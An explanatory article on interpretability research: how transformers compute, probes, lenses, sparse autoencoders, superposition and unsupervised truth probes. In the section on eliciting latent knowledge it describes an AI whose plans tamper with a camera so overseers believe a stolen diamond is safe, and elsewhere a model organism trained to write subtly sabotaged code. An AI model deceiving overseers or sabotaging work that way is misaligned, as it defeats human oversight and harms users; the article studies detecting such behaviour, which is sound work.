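# What language models represent but do not say: latent knowledge, unwritten computation and the limits of judging a model by its text

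## What does a language model hold besides the words it prints?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again, building the answer one piece at a time. To compute the probabilities, the network does billions of arithmetic operations on long lists of numbers, and almost none of those numbers appear in the answer. Research on latent knowledge tries to find out what these numbers encode, how much of it the text leaves out, and whether the part left out changes what the model writes.

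The question matters because people mostly judge a model by the text it writes. A user checking whether an answer is sound, or a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, usually has little else to go on.

### One prompt, followed through the network

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A model reads and prints text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public tool for inspecting open models, shows how Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google DeepMind, receives the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model receives a marker for the start of the text and then ten tokens, including the colon.

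The model looks up each token in a table that holds one row of numbers per token in its vocabulary. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. The Dallas prompt becomes eleven vectors, one for each position. Each vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and its value at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state.

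Each layer adds to the stream twice. Leaving aside some rescaling, an attention block turns the vector *x* into *y* = *x* + A(*x*), and a feed-forward block then turns *y* into *y* + F(*y*). GPT-2's largest version repeats this 48 times. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written so far. The stream carries information between layers without processing it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

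Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For the current position, each head computes weights over only that position and the earlier ones. It then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions and adds the result to the current position's vector. Without attention, the vector at the last token, "is", would carry no information about Dallas.

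The feed-forward block works on each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, describes the block as a kind of memory in which each unit, or neuron, pairs a pattern with a vector. When the pattern is present in the stream, the neuron adds its vector to the stream. The block is one place where a model can store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

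After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. A program either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token becomes the twelfth position, and the process repeats. Attention can still use the activations at the first eleven positions.

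Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one concept or property. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", raised the score of "Austin". The word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the Texas features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and switched on California features that they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one, so the two-step route is only part of the computation.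 The example was selected from the successful cases, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Stored knowledge and active knowledge

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. A model that can name Springfield as the capital of Illinois still has the means to do so in its weights while it reads about Dallas, but its activations at that moment may contain nothing related to Springfield.

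"The model knows X" can therefore mean that some prompt would bring X out of the weights, or that X is present in the activations now. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean that a stated method can decode X from the activations while the output does not express X in the corresponding way. This definition is useful because anyone who makes the claim has to name the method, and a different method may give a different answer.

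### Instruments for reading and changing activations

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in work on image-recognition networks. They attached a linear classifier to each layer, trained it to name the object in the picture, and kept it from affecting the network. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block.

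Alain and Bengio recognized that a layer cannot add information about the picture, because it computes its output from the layer before. Everything the last probe used was already in the pixels, and the layers rearranged it until a simple classifier could use it. A probe thus measures how accessible a fact is at some point in the network, not whether the fact is there in principle or whether the network uses it. Even in an untrained network for reading handwritten digits, with random weights, the early layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

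Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A probe for false statements with an AUC of 0.9 gives the false statement the higher score in nine out of ten pairs of one false and one true statement. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, doesn't need the labelled examples that a probe does. It applies the unembedding to an activation from the middle of the network, as if the activation came from the last layer, and shows which tokens score highest. On GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses and the later ones refined them. For a text that began "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model first favoured "autoreceptor" and only later the correct "autoregressive". Researchers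 can also apply the unembedding to a single feature's direction. For example, Neuronpedia lists a feature at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B whose direction raises the scores of "Texas", "Texan", "Dallas" and "Austin".

The logit lens assumes that all layers encode things in the same coordinates, which may not be true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) described another correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would shift the model's scores for each token at the current and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either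 immediately or later.

Feature lists like Neuronpedia's require a further tool, the sparse autoencoder, because features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Models store more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation vector.

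All these methods read. Three others intervene, and so can show whether an internal state affects the output:

- Steering adds a direction to an activation. A common recipe averages the activations on prompts that show some property, subtracts the average on prompts that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference.
- Ablation removes a direction or a component, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the answer survives, the model did not depend on that component alone.
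- Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run. To find where a model retrieves the location of Seattle's Space Needle, Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled the input vectors for the name, which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored activations from an intact run one at a time. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result: feed-forward blocks retrieve the fact early, at the tokens of the name, and attention later carries it to the final position.

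Interventions give better evidence than probes and lenses but take far more compute, because each one needs its own run of the model. Researchers therefore tend to search with probes and lenses and confirm what they find with interventions.

### Four things that "hidden" can mean

Writers on this subject call several different things hidden, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

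Information can be present in a model's activations without showing in its output probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, and the J-lens finds "ERROR" in the activations. The next token of a program is normally more program, so the probabilities at that point need not reflect the bug. A later component can also suppress information before it reaches the output. Oliver's Notes mentions attention heads that lower the score of a token that has already appeared in the text, even when earlier layers had promoted it.

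Other information is present in the model's output probabilities but is lost when the program picks a token. Suppose a model must answer YES or NO. It may give YES a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, but if it prints YES, the reader sees the same word. The logit margin, the difference between the logits of the two answers, is about 0.04 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Anyone can recover this information without looking inside the model, either from the probabilities or by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

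A model can also carry out computation that it never writes down, as with "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. In another example, Anthropic's researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens found "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Models often write out steps before an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, but the written steps may not include all the computation the model did.

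Finally, a model may have a disposition that appears only on some inputs. Anthropic's researchers examined a model whose training had led it to write subtly sabotaged code. A model deliberately given a known hidden property so that others can test detection methods on it is called a model organism. On ordinary coding requests, this model's output could look unremarkable. Its weights determine what it would do with a different input, and a lucky choice of prompt could expose that behavior without special tools. The J-lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies to ordinary requests, and showed nothing of the kind in an unmodified model. But a disposition need not leave a trace on inputs that do not trigger it. Ordinary models have undiscovered dispositions too. Elhage and colleagues observed that users and developers routinely find new capabilities in a large model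 years after its training.

The following sections treat these four separately because each needs its own test. For example, reading the probabilities will not reveal a bug that registers only in the middle layers, and a thousand harmless transcripts do not rule out a trigger that none of them contained.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Probes gave researchers a way to investigate what a network encodes. A capable model might encode something important and leave people ignorant of it. The best-known statement of this worry is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera feed so far and a possible plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system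 searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to the people who watch it.

Some plans look good because they tamper with the camera, so the screen still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, so it contains information that is missing from the video, which is all that people see.

One possible remedy is to add a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and to train it on simple situations where people are sure of the right answer. Christiano and colleagues argued that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training, because they would agree on every question about simple situations. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person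 would conclude from watching the video. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the training data favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. In a case of expert tampering, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is safe.

This thought experiment relies on a simplified predictor that reasons over an explicit network of probabilities. Christiano and colleagues conceded that real systems would be messier but saw no reason why that should make honest reporting easier. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so it was enough that nobody could rule the simulator out. They did not show that training would produce it. How often real networks learn the simulator or honest reporting is an empirical question that the argument leaves open.

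ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, notes that people usually find out what a model encodes by asking it in some form, a test that a human simulator would pass. Probes have the same problem, because a probe that researchers fit to statements labelled true or false may pick up either truth or what the labellers would have believed, and researchers cannot tell which from easy statements alone.

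## What is lost between a model's internal state and the token it picks?

In the last step of its computation, a language model uses its final vector to pick a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Picking one token conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Storing the vector at 16 bits per number takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as many.

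The 3,900-fold ratio compares storage sizes, which count every pattern of bits that could occur, though nearly all of those patterns never do. It therefore doesn't show that the model knows 3,900 times as much as it prints at each step. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so an activation cannot carry more information about the prompt than the prompt contains. For a ten-token prompt, that is at most 170 bits, however long the vector. Many of the vector's 65,536 bits also store trailing digits, and rounding them off usually makes little difference to the output.

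The figure of 17 bits is also an upper limit. A reader who could have predicted a token with 99% confidence gains about 0.01 bits from seeing it. It is therefore more useful to ask how much information about a particular fact is preserved at each stage between the internal state and the chosen token than to ask how large the state is.

### From the final state to the logits to the answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a way to ask this. Let Z be some fact, such as which of two answers is right. Let R be the final state, the vector just before the unembedding, and let S be the logits of the candidate answers. Write H(Z|R) for the average uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains for someone who knows R and makes the best possible use of it. Then:

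H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|chosen answer)

The inequality holds because the model computes the logits from the state and the answer from the logits, and no computation can add information about Z that its input lacked. The unembedding loses H(Z|S) − H(Z|R) of the information about Z, and choosing an answer loses a further H(Z|chosen answer) − H(Z|S).

Their counterexample shows how easily a researcher could confuse these two losses. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, R equals Z, and the logits for the answers 0 and 1 are (0, Z − 2). The logits are then (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The answer 0 scores higher either way, so the model prints 0 every time and is wrong half the time. Its answer leaves one bit of uncertainty about Z, but the logits leave none because the second logit reveals Z. Softmax preserves this difference, giving the answer 0 a probability of 0.88 when Z is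 0 and 0.73 when Z is 1.

This model loses nothing until it chooses an answer, so anyone with access to its probabilities could recover Z without a probe. A researcher who trained a probe on R would find it right on every one of the model's errors, and might well report that the model had the answer internally and lost it on the way to the output. A real model whose threshold for YES is too high could behave the same way, answering NO every time while its logit margins still separated true statements from false ones.

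Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, loses information between its final state and its logits, before it picks a token. Each prompt listed six pairs linking a name to a task, added some distracting tokens and asked for the task that went with one of the names. The researchers trained one decoder on the final state and another on the logits of 25 candidate tasks, then tested both on a new wording. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the state decoder found the right task 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%. The researchers detected no advantage for the state, but they could have missed a moderate one because both decoders were poor, with only 20 training examples for each task. Results were compatible on a different task, following a variable through a Python program. Probes often recovered values that the models had got wrong, but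 the probe did not beat the model's own logits on any of six models.

The full list of logits probably loses little of the state, because the vocabulary is much larger than the state's dimension. The logits amount to 128,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. In a smaller example, the state is (*a*, *b*) and the tokens A, B and C have logits *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The state (3, 1) gives logits of 3, 1 and 4, and the state (1, 3) gives 1, 3 and 4. C has the highest logit both times, as it does whenever *a* and *b* are both positive. A reader could work out *a* and *b* from the logits, but could tell only that both are positive from the choice of C.

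The same holds at full size as long as the 4,096 columns of the unembedding are linearly independent, so ordinary linear algebra can recover the state. It recovers the normalised state but not the original scale, because the model rescales the final vector before multiplying it by the unembedding. Rounding makes the result slightly less precise. A company that shows users only the few most likely tokens also withholds nearly all of the equations used to recover the state.

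At the last step, most of the loss comes from picking the token. But a fact that is easy to read halfway through the network may be hard to read by the last layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy gap between probes on the best layer and the final layer widened during training, reaching about 32 percentage points by the end. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this does not show the information disappearing, since a probe can also fail when later layers rearrange it. Someone who reads only the logits may still miss a fact that a probe could detect in the middle of the network.

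### How an activation can matter later

The model uses the final state at each position only to compute the logits for the next token. Activations at lower layers can also affect every later position through attention, so an activation can leave the next token unchanged and still change a later one.

Suppose two coordinates of a middle-layer activation matter. The first sets the margin of YES over NO at the current position, and the second has no effect there. Whether the activation is (3, 0) or (3, 5), the margin is 3 and the model prints YES. Several tokens later, the model chooses between YES and NO again, and without a contribution from the earlier position the margin would be −1. An attention head at the later position gives the earlier one a weight of 0.4 and adds its weighted second coordinate to the margin. With (3, 0), the head adds nothing and the model prints NO. With (3, 5), it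 adds 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the margin becomes 1 and the model prints YES.

In general, if the attention weight *α* stays fixed, a change *δ* in the earlier activation adds *α*·O·V·*δ* to the later position, where V and O are fixed matrices belonging to the head. O·V·*δ* can be large even when *δ* barely affects the current logits. *δ* can also change the current logits without changing the printed token. If YES leads by 3 and *δ* cuts the lead to 1, the model still prints YES.

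An activation can affect later tokens without changing the next one, so the J-lens counts its effects on both. A researcher who alters an activation and finds the next token unchanged has therefore not shown that the activation has no effect.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the state at the last position drives the prediction of the next token, and that earlier states matter only insofar as they shape it. So an activation that does not change the current logits, and that no later position draws on, has no effect on the text.

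### If the text determines the activations, is anything hidden?

One objection is that the activations can't hold anything extra, because the weights and the text together determine every activation. Running the same tokens through the same weights produces the same numbers, apart from rounding. Chance enters only when the program draws a token, which then appears in the text. Given the weights and the full text, including any instructions the user was not shown, no uncertainty about the activations remains.

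For a given model, the text determines the internal state. The state therefore adds no information to the text, and it can't contain a private memory that differs while the text stays the same. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a standard transformer also gives different prompts different final states at the last position. This property is called injectivity, and it means that the state identifies the prompt.

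Nikolaou and colleagues' proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights keep the two prompts apart, for instance by making a head attend to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different final states, and the researchers also showed that gradient descent does not make those states equal. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same final state.

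"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the activation there, and moves on to the next position with that token in place. SIPIT needs the activations at every position of some layer. Recovering the prompt from the last position's activation alone is possible in principle, but the paper gives no efficient way to do it.

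The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. A final state stored in 65,536 bits can take at most 2^65,536 values. There are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that, so some long prompts must share a final state. Such a pair may never come up in practice, because almost all strings of that length are gibberish. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly concedes that transformers are not strictly invertible but are invertible on restricted inputs. In practice, it counts a model as invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it.

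If the text determines the state and the state determines the text, then total information is the wrong thing to measure. By that measure, a model's activations after reading about Dallas contain nothing that the prompt and the weights did not, even once the model has worked out "Texas". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does register the difference. They fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, for example all linear classifiers. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that a member of the family can reach in predicting Y with no input, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach with X. The usable information that X holds about Y is the improvement:

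I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Let X be two random bits, *a* and *b*, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X determines Y, so X has one bit of information about Y in the ordinary sense. But no linear classifier on *a* and *b* can do better than guessing, so for that family the usable information is zero. If a layer of a network computes the product *ab* and stores it alongside *a* and *b*, the usable information rises to one bit, because Y equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is linear in the three stored numbers. Xu and colleagues note that computation can create usable information, although it can never create information in the ordinary sense.

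*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encrypted text, which contains more usable information once decrypted. Usable information depends on V, the family of functions available to extract it. If V contains every possible function, the measure reduces to ordinary information and decryption makes no difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) distinguishes what information a representation encodes from how it encodes it, and usable information captures the latter.

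An observer with the weights, the text and unlimited time could derive everything in a model's activations. But the activations hold the results of computation already done, in a form that later layers, and sometimes a simple probe, can use. For example, the J-lens found "ERROR" in Claude's activations as it read faulty code. The bug was in the visible text, but a reader would have had to find it. An observer who has the weights can recompute the activations by running the model once, but then has to interpret them. An observer without the weights has to work out the same results another way, and may have no way to do so if the model is more capable than the observer.

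The drawback of this reply is that whether something is hidden always depends on the tools of the person looking for it. A powerful enough decoder will find almost anything in an activation, because the activation contains the prompt.

### Features that share space

Superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features, also makes an activation hard to read. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that a space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* features at right angles to one another, so if there are more, some must overlap.

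In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and others studied the overlap in a very small network. The network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter vector *h* = W*x*, then estimates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature.

A network can store three features in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. It reads each feature by measuring how far *h* extends along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With *b* set to zero, ReLU replaces the negative readings with zeros, and the network recovers the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers both at half strength. If all three are on at strength 1, their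 directions cancel, *h* is zero and the network recovers nothing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the matrix WᵀW as a record of this interference. In this example, the matrix has 1 along the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

This trade-off is worthwhile if the features are rare. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide about 3 times in 10,000, and the network handles every other case without error. If the network had kept two features at right angles and dropped the third, it would have lost the third every time it appeared, or 100 times in 10,000.

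In a space with more dimensions, each extra feature adds less noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. A model can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions before the noise becomes serious. The unembedding also has to use overlapping directions, since its 128,000 token directions cannot all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions.

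These results may not all carry over to real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* expected superposition and neurons that respond to several unrelated things to generalise, but called its results about geometry "much more uncertain".

### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder separates overlapping features. It computes feature strengths *f* = ReLU(W₁*x* + *b*₁) from an activation *x*, then reconstructs the activation as W₂*f* + *b*₂. Training penalises the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The standard version also penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. After training, each column of W₂ is a candidate feature direction.

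Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023. They had concluded that building a network with sparse activations was not enough to stop neurons from mixing concepts. They reported that the learned features were easier to interpret than the neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, they split 512 neurons into anywhere from about 2,000 to 100,000 features.

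A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's internal state exactly, and the error can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Anyone who studies only the autoencoder's features will miss whatever it drops. Finding clear features also doesn't prove that the network learned them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

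It is also unclear whether features are directions at all. If they are, a longer step along one direction should give more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered one task but steered an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt grants that linear probes and steering often work well. The results show that direction alone doesn't determine what an activation will do. They don't show that models ordinarily use directions this way, because Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors.

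### Are neurons legible after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, had helped establish that view, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was based on misread evidence.

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use, but Cammarata found that nothing later in the network read that combination back out. When Cammarata retrained the network with a more modern architecture,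 keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that come to respond to related inputs, like one that responded to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations.

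*Media Monitor* lists some readers who were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. A second model, given a short written description of a neuron, could distinguish text that activated that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several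 unrelated roles.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the count for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not touch the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. It does suggest that explaining a single token in a large model could mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of jobs.

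*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

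Neurons now look much more readable than they did in 2023, though the strongest figures come from a handful of models. Superposition would remain even if every neuron were readable, because neurons write into the much narrower residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would have to pass through the narrow stream, where unrelated ones can appear connected. A probe or lens that reads the residual stream has to deal with this overlap even if every neuron has a single function.

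## When does reading an internal state show that the model uses it?

Suppose a probe can predict almost perfectly, from a model's activations, whether a sentence the model has just read is true. That accuracy does not establish that the model keeps track of truth or that it relies on truth when answering.

### What a linear probe does

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. For an activation *a*, it computes

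p = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)),

and p serves as the probability that the property is present. Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. If *a* = (1.5, 1), *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0, then *w*·*a* + *b* = 2 and p is about 0.88. Researchers choose *w* and *b* so that p comes out high on labelled examples that have the property and low on those that lack it. Since *w* is as long as the activation, it is also a direction in activation space, which researchers can later use for steering.

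Fitting a probe requires only activations and labels. It doesn't depend on what the model does after the probed layer, so the probe may find information that the model never uses. The probe may also track a different property that correlates with the labels, or it may learn the task from the labelled examples and use the activation only to identify the input.

A probe can easily learn the task itself because each activation contains so many numbers. With 4,096 of them, a linear probe can normally fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,000 examples, even one decided by coin flips. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, but this isn't enough if those examples repeat words from the training set. A probe for parts of speech can identify the word "dog" from its activation and apply the label it learned for that word, "noun". It can then be right about a new sentence even if the model represents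 nothing about nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these invented tags. No model could have learned tags the researchers had just made up, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

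A linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. The control also changed which layer of ELMo looked better. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real task, but the second gave higher selectivity, which is the gap between real and control accuracy.

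Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the control is an unnatural task that rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe, so while a large gap between real-task and control accuracy is reassuring, its exact size means little.

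Control tasks also can't detect a probe that tracks the wrong property. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from activations whether two Qwen3 reasoning models had solved a hard mathematics problem. The probe reached an AUC of 0.81, while a classifier that used only eleven features of the written solution, such as the number and length of its sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Most of the probe's success could therefore be matched without the activations. When the task was to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, no single probe beat a rule that selected a late step based on the solution's length.

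### The search for a truth direction

A probe trained on labels may learn what the labellers believe, as ARC worried, and people can't label questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

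CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then fits a probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, minimising the average over all questions of

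[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 for every text would meet that condition, so the second term penalises uncertainty. It is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1). Because the formula contains no labels, it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

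CCS got 71.2% of answers right on average across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's adjusted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect if the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

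A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, which is the lowest possible value and the same as a perfect truth detector's.

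Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof does not show that a linear probe can express such a feature or that training would find it. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

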